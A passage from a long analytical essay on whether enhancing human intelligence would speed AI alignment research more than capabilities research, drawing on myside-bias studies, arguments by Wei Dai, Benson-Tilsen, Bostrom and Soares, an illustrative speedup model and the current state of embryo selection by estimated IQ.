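The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested more directly whether intelligence reduces myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports one's own opinion or group. American students read that a certain car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about 51% thought Germany should ban it when it was an American car on German roads. Students with higher test scores were about as biased as the others.

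Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak reviewed many such experiments in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013). *Against the smarts fetish*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their conclusion that the size of myside bias "shows very little relation to intelligence". Stanovich had claimed more broadly in the Taipei Times (2009) that intelligence is at best a mild predictor of rational thinking, and that some rational thinking skills are completely unrelated to it.

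*Re-introducing Cognitive Complexity* (2019), which combines 74 samples with 18,973 people in total, reports a correlation of only 0.19 between mental ability and cognitive complexity, the extent to which people think about their surroundings in several dimensions at once. A theorist might need a lot of cognitive complexity to notice the many ways a definition could fail.

Many participants in the myside experiments were university students, who differ less in intelligence than people in general. This could hide part of a relationship between intelligence and the bias, as it does in the studies of employees. But if intelligence strongly reduced the bias, some of that effect should still have shown up among students, so I think these experiments are the strongest evidence against the third premise.

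It is evidence against only part of the premise. Someone can have a large myside bias and still be much better than other people at finding a mistake in a proof or an opponent's argument. The bias is most harmful when people judge their own ideas and nobody else can easily correct them, which is often the case in conceptual research. Intelligence might therefore help people produce and criticise ideas without making them much better at giving up a favourite one.

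In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks they do it less when a danger seems concrete. For example, someone who understands how viruses spread fears a used needle even though the virus is invisible. People who understood AI better might likewise find its risks harder to ignore. Benson-Tilsen also argues that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, so people with more brainpower should be better at them.

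That is plausible, but the experiments suggest that the improvement is not automatic. *HIA and X-risk part 2* compares greater ability without wisdom to a three-year-old with an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. Such a child could be disastrous, whereas one with both would not be very dangerous.

### Why philosophers agree so little

If intelligence worked as well in philosophy as in mathematics, one might expect very intelligent philosophers to have settled more of philosophy's big questions. David Chalmers argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015) that philosophers have converged on the truth much less than mathematicians and scientists have. A 2009 survey he helped run put 30 major questions to professional philosophers, and more than 80% favoured the same answer on only one of them, whether the external world exists.

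Chalmers points out that a philosophical argument seldom forces an opponent to agree. A mathematician who accepts the axioms has to accept a valid proof, but a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject one of the premises. The two sides then debate that premise and come to understand the question better without agreeing on the answer.

The questions that remain in philosophy have also been selected for difficulty. When philosophers find a reliable way to answer a question, it often becomes part of a science, as many questions about matter and motion did. The ones left are those that nobody has yet found a reliable way to answer, so low agreement on them is weak evidence of how useful intelligence was for the others. Chalmers also considers the possibility that people aren't clever enough to answer some of the remaining questions. Enhancement might help a great deal if that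 is the reason for the disagreement, but much less if the questions have no determinate answers or people use the same words to mean different things.

Agreement among specialists isn't a reliable test of who is right either. In the same survey, about 73% of philosophers leaned towards atheism, but about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion leaned towards theism. The specialists may know the arguments better, but religious people are also more likely to choose that speciality. Similarly, the most intelligent philosophers might agree with one another because they had found the truth or because they had similar backgrounds.

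### The intelligent people who don't work on AI risk

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for designing an early form of digital money, favours pausing AI development and using genetic enhancement to produce people who can solve the remaining philosophical problems. But in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Dai objected to relying on intelligence. Assuming a personal IQ of 145, Dai estimated that about 11 million people are more intelligent, yet almost all of them, including Terence Tao, are not trying to do anything about AI risk. Ten years ago the reason might have been that they had never thought about AI, but that is no longer a good explanation. Dai concludes that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and what to do about them, seems to depend surprisingly little on intelligence. If so, enhancement would do little for a world that is short of strategic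 competence, and could give it more difficult problems to deal with.

Wei Dai has noticed something similar in academic philosophy. Six years after publishing a list of alignment problems that philosophers could work on, Dai had received a few comments calling it helpful but knew of no concrete work that had followed. Dai thinks the profession may have a cultural or structural problem. If so, lack of ability was not what held the philosophers back.

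The estimate of 11 million is probably too high. It assumes an average IQ of 100 for the whole world, but a commenter pointed out that test makers set the average using people in rich, healthy countries. With a world average of 90, the number would be about one million, and Dai got between 6 and 7.5 million using estimates by country. Dai's argument works about equally well with any of these numbers.

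The argument has a more serious weakness. People working on AI risk are rare at every level of intelligence, so intelligence could be strongly related to working on AI risk even though nearly all of the most intelligent people do something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 people work on AI risk and that 200 of them are among 5 million people with an IQ above 145. Then one in 25,000 people in that group would work on AI risk, compared with one in 4 million in the whole population of 8 billion, so people in the group would be 160 times as likely to do so as the average person.

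Working on something else also isn't clear evidence of poor strategic judgement. Some very intelligent people have heard the arguments and disagree with them, while others care more about mathematics or think they could not contribute much. Tao has publicly opposed the way AI companies treat mathematics, so inattention to AI doesn't explain his choice. But Dai is right that intelligence is far from enough to make somebody work on the problem. With the same invented numbers, a million more people with an IQ above 145 would add only 40 people to the field.

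Benson-Tilsen tentatively replies that strategic competence belongs to a group of rare abilities that also includes solving deep philosophical problems, organising large groups and understanding other people very well. Each requires high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence still helps a lot if someone has those traits. It can also partly make up for lacking them, though inefficiently, and only if the person has picked up the right ideas from other people.

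On this view, we should expect most very intelligent people to lack strategic competence. If one person in 1,000 had the other traits and they were unrelated to intelligence, 5 million people with an IQ above 145 would include about 5,000 with them. An extra million such people would add another 1,000. Enhancement would increase the number of people with the full combination, although most enhanced people would still not have it.

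The reply is reasonable but hard to test. Since nobody knows what the other traits are, Benson-Tilsen can attribute any very intelligent person's poor judgement to a lack of them. The reply also weakens the third premise, because it implies that intelligence would help with conceptual problems mainly in people who already had those traits. The benefit of enhancement would then depend on how common the traits were and whether upbringing or education could spread them.

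### Beyond the range of the data

How far enhancement would go beyond the evidence depends on who receives it. A gain of 50 points would give someone who would otherwise have had an average IQ a score of 150. People with IQs that high are rare, but psychologists have followed some of them for decades. The same gain would give someone who would otherwise have had an IQ of 130 a score of 180. If the usual bell curve held that far, about one person in 20 million would score 180 or higher, or roughly 400 people alive today.

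Studies of job performance contain almost no information about people with extremely high IQs. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* covers 40,740 people. A random sample of that size would include about 55 with an IQ above 145 and perhaps one above 160. The meaning of a score above 160 is also uncertain, because test makers define IQ scores by comparing people with a sample of the population, and a sample of a few thousand will usually contain nobody at that level.

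One way to extrapolate is to assume that ability causes performance and that each extra point helps by the same amount. The improvement in performance is then

gain in performance = correlation × gain in ability,

with both gains in standard deviations. Fifty IQ points is 3.3 standard deviations. With the recent correlation of 0.22, an average worker would improve by about 0.7 standard deviations and overtake about 77% of workers in the same job. With the older correlation of 0.51, the gain would be 1.7 standard deviations, enough to overtake about 96%.

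Neither figure is much evidence about research that depends on finding an idea nobody has had. Extra intelligence might make no difference until a person could understand the whole problem at once, and then make a very large difference. Many people could never prove a difficult theorem that a good mathematician might prove in a week. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay argues that humans are only just intelligent enough to have technology, so even 20 or 30 extra IQ points might make a significant difference to problems like alignment. But the remaining conceptual problems might be nearly as hard for someone with an IQ of 180 as they are for people now.

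Benson-Tilsen concedes that nobody understands the extremes of mental performance, and lists this as one reason enhancement might be dangerous. An unexpected tendency shared by people with very high ability, such as overconfidence, could have large effects if there were many of them.

Psychologists could test part of the premise without enhancing anyone's intelligence. They could measure the intelligence of people with similar training in philosophy, then have them rate the arguments in LMCA, the largest part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. If the more intelligent people's ratings were consistently closer to those the experts reached after hours of discussion, that would be some evidence that intelligence helps people judge arguments without feedback. In a harder version, participants could write new objections, which experts would rate without knowing who wrote them. The results would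 apply at best to people with IQs up to about 150, because psychologists would struggle to find enough people above that level to test.

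## Whether smarter people would speed alignment more than capabilities

An ability that helps all research equally gives alignment no advantage over capabilities research. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) illustrates this with an imaginary "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. Using it would be like playing a film faster, with the same events in the same order. Supporters of human enhancement therefore need a reason to think that extra intelligence would help alignment research more than capabilities research. They have proposed several since 2011, and some of the facts they cite are also used to argue against enhancement.

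### Two intelligence thresholds

In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), Wei Dai proposed one reason why smarter people might speed alignment more than capabilities. Dai assumed that people need some minimum level of intelligence to have a real chance of building an unsafe superintelligence, and some minimum to build a safe one. The minimum for a safe one can't be lower, because building it also requires working out how to build a superintelligence, and it would be surprising if the two were equal. Dai thought humans seemed barely clever enough to build an unsafe one. We may therefore be between the two minimums, and extra intelligence could bring us up to the higher one.

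Dai also expected the risk of accidentally building an unsafe superintelligence to rise with the builders' intelligence and then fall, because people far below the lower threshold can't build one at all and people far above the higher one can build one safely. On this view, a small enhancement could do harm where a large one would help. Dai wanted a large one, and suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people with IQs of at least 180, while trying to delay AI until they had grown up.

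One commenter objected that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, so a species barely clever enough to invent windmills might still reach the space shuttle if its civilisation lasted. Dai answered that the argument assumed a time limit of a hundred years at most, and that over that period being too slow is as bad as being unable. But the argument is then about speed rather than thresholds of intelligence, and it needs a reason why a lack of intelligence would slow down safe AI more than unsafe AI.

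Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite view at the time. In a passage that Dai quotes, he preferred to work on safe AI directly because enhancement might be the harder problem, just as inflating a bird to the size of a 747 might be harder than building the plane. In that case, people who waited for enhancement could wait too long. Dai replied that if unsafe AI is about as hard as enhancement and safe AI is much harder, work on safe AI takes resources from enhancement and makes unsafe AI more likely to come first. Yudkowsky has since moved much closer to Dai's view. He and Nate Soares now call enhancement the most promising option they know of once governments have halted AI development.

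Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more doubtful in a 2013 instalment of the series *AI Risk and Opportunity*. He thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work out how to build safe AI in 50 to 150 years, provided they worked on the right problems and were not in a race. If they failed, he expected it to be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that these keep rising with IQ above about 140. His main worry was that widespread enhancement would speed up economic growth and science in general, and he leaned towards thinking that a slower-growing world had a better chance of getting safe AI. The organiser of an online reading group on Bostrom's book thinks instead that faster growth would lower the risk (*How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*).

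### When time can replace cleverness

Bostrom argues that if enhancement speeds up science, people will have less time to prepare for superintelligence but will use that time better. Whether this leaves them better prepared depends on how they learn to deal with the problem. He imagines a new weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation. Countries might need decades of experience to learn to live in peace, as the members of the European Union did, and higher intelligence might not shorten those decades much. Enhancement would then bring the weapon sooner and leave people less ready for it.

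Controlling a superintelligence is a different kind of problem, because nobody can practise on one. Extra years would bring little relevant experience, so success depends on how much good thinking people have done before one arrives. If it arrives sooner only because people think faster, they will have done just as much thinking by then as they would have otherwise.

So far the effect is neutral, as it is with the universal accelerator. Bostrom expects it to be better than neutral because AI developers can learn a lot by trial and error, while people working on control mostly can't. For example, a capabilities team of ordinary ability can make up for a lack of insight by running more experiments, but a theorist who can't think of the right definition of corrigibility has no similar option.

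Tsvi Benson-Tilsen develops the same idea in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. Developers can fail to build AGI repeatedly, since everyone survives each failure and learns from it. But Benson-Tilsen assumes that if they build AGI but fail to align it, everyone dies. Alignment therefore allows only one attempt, and people have to solve it in advance by understanding it.

Benson-Tilsen adds that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the patient afterwards. It is also easier to pile up nuclear material until it melts down than to build a working reactor. Benson-Tilsen concludes that a greater supply of difficult ideas would raise the chance of good outcomes more than the chance of bad ones.

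That conclusion doesn't follow from the surgery example alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unsafe superintelligence requires 10 new ideas and a safe one requires 100, and that researchers have one idea a year in each field. If enhancement doubled the rate of ideas in both fields, the unsafe one would arrive after 5 years instead of 10 and the safe one after 50 instead of 100, so the unsafe one would still come first. The need for more understanding explains why alignment is behind, but only the argument about trial and error gives a reason why it would catch up.

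The trial-and-error argument is more convincing, but it has two limits. First, alignment researchers also run experiments, and Joe Carlsmith and Jan Leike expect to make a lot of progress with them. The more they are right, the more time and computing power can replace cleverness in alignment too. Second, smarter people might make capabilities research less dependent on trial and error, which it relies on heavily today partly because nobody understands neural networks well enough to do without it. Muehlhauser accepted that enhancement would probably make designers' understanding more important in AI development, and hardware and accumulated knowledge less important, but he doubted the effect would be large enough to change the outcome.

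Enhancement could also affect which problems people choose to work on. Bostrom thinks more capable people and societies would be more likely to see that the control problem matters. Dai argued in 2011 that smarter developers would find making AI safe less of an extra burden, and so be less tempted to skip the safety work. Benson-Tilsen expects some social pressure as well. A capabilities researcher can now dismiss critics as not understanding the technology, but would find that harder if the critics were obviously smarter and knew more about AI. These effects could be large, since moving a researcher from capabilities to alignment slows one field and speeds up the other. But the evidence for them is poor, and Dai later pointed out that almost none of the most intelligent people alive work on AI risk.

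### Work that cannot be divided

Soares has argued that adding people can't speed up some alignment work. In his example, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, alignment can just be ready in time. Bringing AGI forward by two years would make alignment late, even if researchers got all 900 person-years done in exchange.

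Soares expects work close to observing current models to be fairly easy to divide among researchers, since a large group can make many observations at once. Finding the right concepts is harder to divide. He thinks general relativity, for example, required Einstein to spend years rebuilding the ideas alone. Some fields have had to wait even longer, for a generation that learned the old concepts while still young enough to replace them.

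The example shows how enhancement could differ from a large supply of AI agents. Thousands of agents could finish the divisible work very quickly, but unless they could also do the conceptual pieces faster than people, alignment would still take 25 years. Suppose instead that enhancement makes one person's conceptual work *s* times as fast and capabilities research as a whole *c* times as fast. The conceptual pieces will take 25/*s* years and AGI will arrive after 26/*c* years, so alignment is ready in time only if

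*s* ÷ *c* ≥ 25 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.96.

This condition depends on the number of capabilities researchers, through *c*, but not on the number of alignment researchers, as long as there are enough to work on all four pieces. An enhancement that made a million more people good enough to do research, without improving the best theorists, would raise *c* and leave *s* at 1. Even a 10% speedup in capabilities research would then bring AGI forward to about 23.6 years from now, before alignment research was finished.

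Soares invented the numbers, and nobody knows how long the real conceptual work would take or how much time smarter researchers would save. If a field has to wait for a new generation because older researchers won't give up their concepts, smarter researchers may be just as reluctant. The experiments on myside bias give some reason to fear this, since they found little relation between intelligence and bias towards one's own side.

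### Benson-Tilsen's case against

Benson-Tilsen sets out the opposing case in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, and assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone. Restricting it to people who would use it well seems wrong and unworkable to Benson-Tilsen. Muehlhauser had also considered reserving an enhancement technique for safety researchers, and thought this would be very hard unless the technique had a side effect, such as a 10% chance of cancer, that only the most devoted would accept.

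The case depends on dividing capabilities research into two kinds, which differ by degree. "Red" research takes ideas that already work and scales them up in very large training runs. "Blue" research looks for new ideas that might matter in the longer term. A shortage of chips mainly holds back Red research. Blue researchers can work with ordinary computers but lack difficult ideas, which smarter people would supply. The claim that intelligence would help capabilities research less than alignment research is therefore much weaker for Blue research than for Red.

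Blue research might also attract enhanced people because it is technical, ambitious and puzzle-like, and people can do it alone. It already has far more researchers than alignment does, often in small groups that know little of each other's work, so they would have more to gain from working together. Governments would also find it hard to restrict, because a few people can do it with notebooks, without the chips and electricity use that make a large data centre detectable.

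Red research would get less direct help, but it has money and prestige. Benson-Tilsen notes that people still join AI companies after years of public warnings, and that enhanced children would grow up hearing the same warnings and could be drawn by the same salaries. The companies could recruit them deliberately. They might also speed up their work for fear that enhanced people would replace or stop them.

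Work on enhancement could itself help capabilities research. Bostrom discusses this for brain emulation, which would require scientists to learn far more about how brains work. Before they could copy a whole brain, they might learn enough to build an AI that used some of its methods, and Bostrom sees reason to expect such an AI to be more dangerous than one built without them. Embryo selection would carry much less of this risk because it doesn't require knowing how the brain computes.

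Benson-Tilsen also gives reasons why the same brainpower would help alignment less. Capabilities researchers have many partly working systems to improve, so a clever newcomer can soon find something useful to do. Capabilities researchers can also borrow faster algorithms from computer science or ideas from neuroscience, and enhancement would speed up those fields too. Their ideas combine well, since a new training method may work with many model designs and datasets. In alignment, a new idea is often a reason why some approach can't work, which is useful but doesn't give other people much to build on.

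Such results also give newcomers more to learn. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mathematicians have shown that certain families of proof methods can't settle it, and someone who doesn't know these results will probably waste time on one of those methods. A large group of new alignment researchers might likewise repeat one another's mistakes.

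Finally, alignment may depend more on traits that IQ doesn't track well. A theorist has to look for flaws in a favourite idea, keep many constraints in mind and drop interesting questions that don't help. Benson-Tilsen lists patience, humility and wisdom among the traits needed. If a lack of these traits limits progress, doubling a theorist's problem-solving ability might speed up the work by much less than a factor of two.

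Even if smarter people sped up alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment would still be behind. People who want to use an aligned AI to prevent a catastrophe also first have to make the capabilities advances needed to build it. Regulation might fall behind too, because explaining the danger of AI to voters and politicians takes patient work, and most of the people who need to understand it are already alive and would not be enhanced much.

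Much of Benson-Tilsen's case against enhancement starts, like Bostrom's argument, from the fact that capabilities researchers have plenty of experiments to run. Bostrom infers that they need intelligence less, while Benson-Tilsen's case implies that they can use more of it. Either could be right, depending on what a capabilities team lacks. A team with spare chips and few good ideas would gain a lot from a brilliant new colleague, while a team with a long backlog of experiments would gain only if the colleague chose better ones. In March 2024 interviews with five current or former AI company researchers, one described such a backlog, and the five disagreed about how much it would help to choose experiments better.

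For Red research, Bostrom's argument seems the better of the two, because the companies spend heavily on computing power and would presumably buy less if cleverness could easily replace it. It is harder to see why alignment would gain more than Blue research, since both depend on rare ideas. Blue researchers can at least test their ideas eventually, which helps a moderately clever person more than a brilliant one. If AGI comes from scaling up present methods, the comparison with Blue research matters little. If AGI needs another invention as important as the transformer, enhancement could speed up that invention about as much as it speeds up alignment.

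### A few extraordinary minds or many bright ones

Benson-Tilsen frames part of the disagreement as a question of who becomes smarter. Alignment would benefit most from more *extremely* smart people, who might find ideas that nobody else could. Capabilities research would also benefit from many more *somewhat* smart people, because it has enough separate projects for them to work on. The same average gain in IQ could therefore favour either field.

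Two hypothetical programmes raise IQ among a million children whose scores would otherwise follow the usual bell curve. The first adds 10 points to every child's IQ. The second adds 50 points for 1,000 children chosen at random and nothing for the rest.

| Programme | IQ above 130 | IQ above 160 |
|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 22,750 | 32 |
| 10 points for everyone | 91,200 | 430 |
| 50 points for 1,000 children | 23,600 | 280 |

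The second programme comes close to the case that favours alignment. It multiplies the number of people with IQs above 160 by about nine, but increases the number above 130 by only 4%. The first programme quadruples the number above 130, which would give AI companies many more capable engineers.

But the first programme also produces more people above 160 than the second. A small shift in the whole curve has its largest proportional effect at the extremes, so it is hard for a society to get many bright people without also getting some extraordinary ones. If conceptual alignment work depended only on the number of people above 160, and capabilities research only on the number above 130, we should expect both programmes to favour alignment.

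Those assumptions are too favorable to alignment. The extraordinary people could join AI companies, and Soares's example suggests that having 13 times as many theorists would not make the indivisible work go 13 times as fast. It might only improve the chance that one of them had the right idea. Shortening that work would take a person better than any theorist now alive, and neither column shows how many such people there would be or what they could do. This is a reason for supporters to care more about how far enhancement can go than about how many people receive it. Dai's idea that small gains might do harm is another.

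### Whether anyone could check their conclusions

Suppose an enhanced researcher claims to know how to align a superintelligence and supports the claim with a 500-page argument that no ordinary expert can follow. Testing the method directly on a superintelligence would be too dangerous, so people would have to decide whether to trust the researcher. A company whose AI had written the same argument would face much the same decision.

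Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that sufficiently intelligent people would know when they were right. They think that if today's researchers believed they had solved alignment, their belief would not be good evidence that they had, and they compare these researchers to alchemists who were sure they were learning to turn lead into gold. Einstein, however, worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks showed its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares think people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalising and correct for it, so that they would still make mistakes but would no longer be systematically overconfident.

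This would require a very large improvement. Suppose 5% of a team's alignment ideas would work, and the team accepts all of those but also one in five of the others. Then only about 21% of the ideas it accepts will work. To raise that to 95%, the team could accept at most about one in 360 of the bad ideas, so it would have to make this error about 70 times less often.

People that good at judging their own ideas may be possible, but the evidence on human intelligence doesn't suggest that IQ alone would produce them. Einstein is also a mixed example, since he spent much of his later life on a unified theory of physics that never succeeded. In a 2011 reply to a sceptic, Dai assumed a more modest ability. If even researchers as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann couldn't attempt safe AI without unacceptable risk, Dai expected them to realise it and look for a less direct approach.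 Recognising that a problem is too hard is probably easier than confirming that a solution is right.

Some of the difficulties the UK's AI Security Institute sees in checking AI research would be smaller for research by enhanced people. A scientific career rewards people for convincing their colleagues, but it doesn't put them through millions of scored attempts, as AI training does. An enhanced person's mistakes would probably be more familiar than an AI's, at least if the enhancement was modest. Enhanced people would also have different upbringings and teachers, so they should share fewer errors than copies of one model do.

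Ordinary experts might be unable to follow the arguments of either enhanced people or AI tools. Benson-Tilsen's case against enhancement also casts some doubt on the advantages of enhanced people. Society might find it hard to notice when they were mistaken, lying or overconfident. If the first enhanced people formed a close community, they might share the same errors and fail to correct each other. They might also be persuasive enough to talk everyone else into letting them build AGI.

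Enhanced researchers could help by explaining their work. Thousands of physics students can follow general relativity, although hardly any of them could have invented it, and someone who understands a subject very well can often find a simpler argument for the same conclusion. Other people could then check each step, but they would find it harder to check that the argument had left nothing out, which matters most in a safety argument.

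Carlsmith offers a different reason to trust enhanced people's research. They might have human-like values by default, and a researcher who wants humanity to survive has no reason to hide a flaw in a safety plan, so reviewers would have to worry mainly about honest mistakes. Before people can trust research because of the AI that produced it, developers have to learn how to give an AI acceptable values, which is a large part of the problem they want it to solve.

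Carlsmith says only that available methods "might" have this result. It is most plausible for embryo selection or modest changes to a living brain, which leave most of a person's mind as it was, and less certain for brain emulation, where a small copying error could change a person's character. Good values would not make the research correct either, since many kind and honest people have held mistaken philosophical views all their lives. Carlsmith also notes that anyone who doubts that AIs as good as the best human experts could solve alignment needs to explain why enhanced humans would do better.

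Human-like values include ambition, and a group of people far more capable than everyone else might want power. Gregor Betz's argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017) lists a further danger, that enhancement is itself a path to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that enhanced researchers would only need to become clever enough to solve alignment, and would not have to keep their values while becoming vastly more intelligent. They accept that a power grab is a reasonable fear, and propose starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly, and having them work in an institution with good incentives.

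That remedy is hard to combine with enhancement that is open to everyone. An alignment institute could still hire the most trustworthy enhanced people, and their colleagues could spend years watching how they behaved before relying on their judgement. But the institute would have no control over the others, and an AI company could hire anyone it had turned down.

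## How large the difference could be and when it would matter

Nobody has measured how much AI tools or smarter researchers speed up conceptual alignment research, so any estimate of how much more they help it than capabilities research has to start from guesses. A small mathematical model can show which guesses affect the estimate most. Timing also matters, because researchers already use AI tools every day, whereas a child born today with a large genetic advantage would not do research until the 2040s.

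### A model with invented numbers

Suppose researchers in some field spend a share *c* of their time on thinking they can check, such as writing and testing code. They spend a share *u* on thinking they can't check, such as choosing a definition, and a share *k* waiting for computers to finish experiments. The three shares add up to 1. If some form of help makes checkable thinking *a* times as fast and uncheckable thinking *b* times as fast, but doesn't shorten the waiting, then

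speedup = 1 ÷ (*c*/*a* + *u*/*b* + *k*).

The shares below are only an illustration.

| Field | Checkable thinking (*c*) | Uncheckable thinking (*u*) | Waiting (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Conceptual alignment research | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Suppose AI tools make checkable thinking 10 times as fast but uncheckable thinking only 1.2 times as fast. A 100-day capabilities project would then need 5 days of checkable thinking instead of 50, about 17 days of uncheckable thinking instead of 20, and the same 30 days of waiting. That comes to about 52 days, a speedup of 1.94. A 100-day alignment project would need 2 days of checkable thinking and about 67 of uncheckable thinking, a speedup of 1.46.

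| Kind of help | *a* | *b* | Capabilities speedup | Alignment speedup | Differential effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools, weak at uncheckable thinking | 10 | 1.2 | 1.94 | 1.46 | 0.75 |
| AI tools, somewhat better at it | 10 | 1.82 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| AI tools, good at it | 10 | 3 | 2.40 | 3.49 | 1.45 |
| Enhancement that doubles all thinking | 2 | 2 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Enhancement that helps less with uncheckable thinking | 2 | 1.3 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 0.98 |

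If AI tools stay weak at thinking that can't be checked and enhancement doubles everything, then AI tools favour capabilities research and enhancement favours alignment research, as the argument for enhancement claims. But fairly small changes to these assumptions can reverse either result.

### What decides the result

Once AI tools make checkable thinking 10 times as fast, there is little of it left to speed up. Even if they made it instant, the capabilities speedup would rise only from 1.94 to 2.14, and the alignment speedup from 1.46 to 1.50. Better conceptual reasoning would matter much more. With these shares, AI tools help both fields equally when

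*b* = 2*a* ÷ (*a* + 1).

This is about 1.8 when *a* is 10, and it never exceeds 2. So AI tools that made uncheckable thinking twice as fast would speed up alignment research more than capabilities research, no matter how good they were at everything else. To favour alignment as much as an enhancement that doubled the speed of all thinking, they would have to make uncheckable thinking about 2.6 times as fast. AI's scores on conceptual reasoning have risen steadily since late 2024, but nobody knows how to convert a score into a value of *b*.

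The break-even value is this low because capabilities researchers spend 30% of their time waiting and alignment theorists spend none. If capabilities researchers never had to wait, and divided their time between the two kinds of thinking in the same proportions as before, AI tools would speed up capabilities research more than alignment research whenever the tools were better at checkable than uncheckable thinking. With *a* at 10 and *b* at 3, the speedups would be 6.0 for capabilities and 3.5 for alignment.

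An enhancement that doubles the speed of all thinking would favor conceptual alignment research only because capabilities researchers have to wait for experiments to run. Without that wait, both fields would go exactly twice as fast. A company could remove much of the difference by buying more chips to shorten the wait, which Tadepalli thinks companies will want to do. If the wait fell by half, capabilities research would go twice as fast too. Smarter researchers could have the same effect without new chips if they chose their experiments so well that they needed only half as many.

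To avoid favouring capabilities, enhancement must also speed up uncheckable thinking, by a factor of at least 1.33 if it doubles the speed of checkable thinking. A lower factor is quite possible, since intelligence seems to do little to reduce people's bias towards their own side. With a factor of 1.3, enhancement would have a differential effect of 0.98, compared with 0.75 for AI tools that are weak at uncheckable thinking. It would then favour capabilities slightly, but less than those tools would.

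All these results assume that everyone in both fields is enhanced. If one researcher in ten thought twice as fast and the rest stayed the same, each field would do about 10% more thinking. Capabilities research would go 1.07 times as fast and alignment research 1.10 times, a differential effect of only 1.03. Alignment research could speed up much more if its progress depended on a few exceptional people and they were among those enhanced.

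### How the model compares with real AI research

AI also improves because companies train it on more chips, and research tools don't directly speed up this growth in computing power. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* attributes half of AI progress to software research and half to growth in computing power. In his example, software research becomes 3.3 times as fast, so overall AI progress becomes 2.15 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3).

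The same adjustment lowers the model's capabilities speedup from 1.94 to 1.47, almost the same as the 1.46 for alignment. AI tools would then make almost no difference to which field finished first. But chips may account for less than half of AI progress, since Anthropic's chief science officer credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. If research supplies three quarters of AI progress, the capabilities speedup is 1.70.

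That happens to match an estimate for Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's report on the company that AI has made its overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Many other combinations of shares and speedups would give the same number, so the match doesn't confirm the model. METR would not be surprised if total progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, and Tadepalli attributes less of the acceleration to AI. As Lorica points out, much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it shows little about how AI affects thinking that can't be checked.

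The model also assumes that researchers can't replace one kind of work with another. Thomas Kwa of METR uses similar reasoning about coding: if half of researchers' work is something other than coding and nothing can replace it, even instant coding can't more than double their output. Kwa's colleagues disagree about the assumptions. In practice, a capabilities researcher who can test ideas with almost no effort may think less about which ones to test, replacing uncheckable thinking with checkable work. An alignment theorist has fewer tests that could replace thinking. The model therefore probably understates how much AI tools favour capabilities research.

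### What enhancement could deliver, and when

Some parents can already choose among embryos by estimated IQ. A clinic fertilises several eggs, a company estimates each embryo's IQ from its genes, and the parents choose which one to implant. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, choosing the highest rather than a random embryo would gain about 7 points.

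A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a genetic score accounts for 12% of the variation in IQ, and predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers. Siblings vary genetically about half as much as the population, so the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs is

15 × √(0.12 ÷ 2) ≈ 3.7 points.

The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 5.7 IQ points. This is far below the 30 to 50 points that *HIA and X-risk part 2* calls strong enhancement.

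Even the small gain is controversial. Porneso reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) that scientists are divided and that professional organisations have called the companies' promises premature and reckless. D'Agostino writes in *Optimized Offspring* (2026) that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

Larger gains would require methods that nobody can yet use safely, such as growing eggs or sperm from stem cells and selecting or editing their DNA over several rounds. One participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong germline enhancement technically possible within 5 or 10 years. The children would need roughly another twenty years before they could do research, so even if the money were available now, they would start work in the early to mid-2050s,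 and there would be few of them at first.

Another participant guessed about 50 years, reasoning that scientists would have to wait for a first, lightly modified generation to grow up healthy before making larger changes in a second. The participant called this a wild guess, but such caution seems realistic, since a mistake could harm a child for life.

Even a modest method that worked on adults could be useful sooner, because they would not need twenty years to grow up. But Benson-Tilsen expects an adult method to take decades as well, without a very large research programme. One reason is poor feedback. Geneticists can learn which variants go with higher intelligence from the many people already alive, whereas someone testing a new brain implant might wait a year for results from only one volunteer. Animal experiments can show whether a method is safe, but not how much it would improve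 human thinking.

Researchers can test much of the stem cell work for germline enhancement in animals or in a dish. If AI tools help most where feedback is good, they may therefore speed up germline methods more than adult ones, although the children would still take just as long to grow up.

### How much a late start costs

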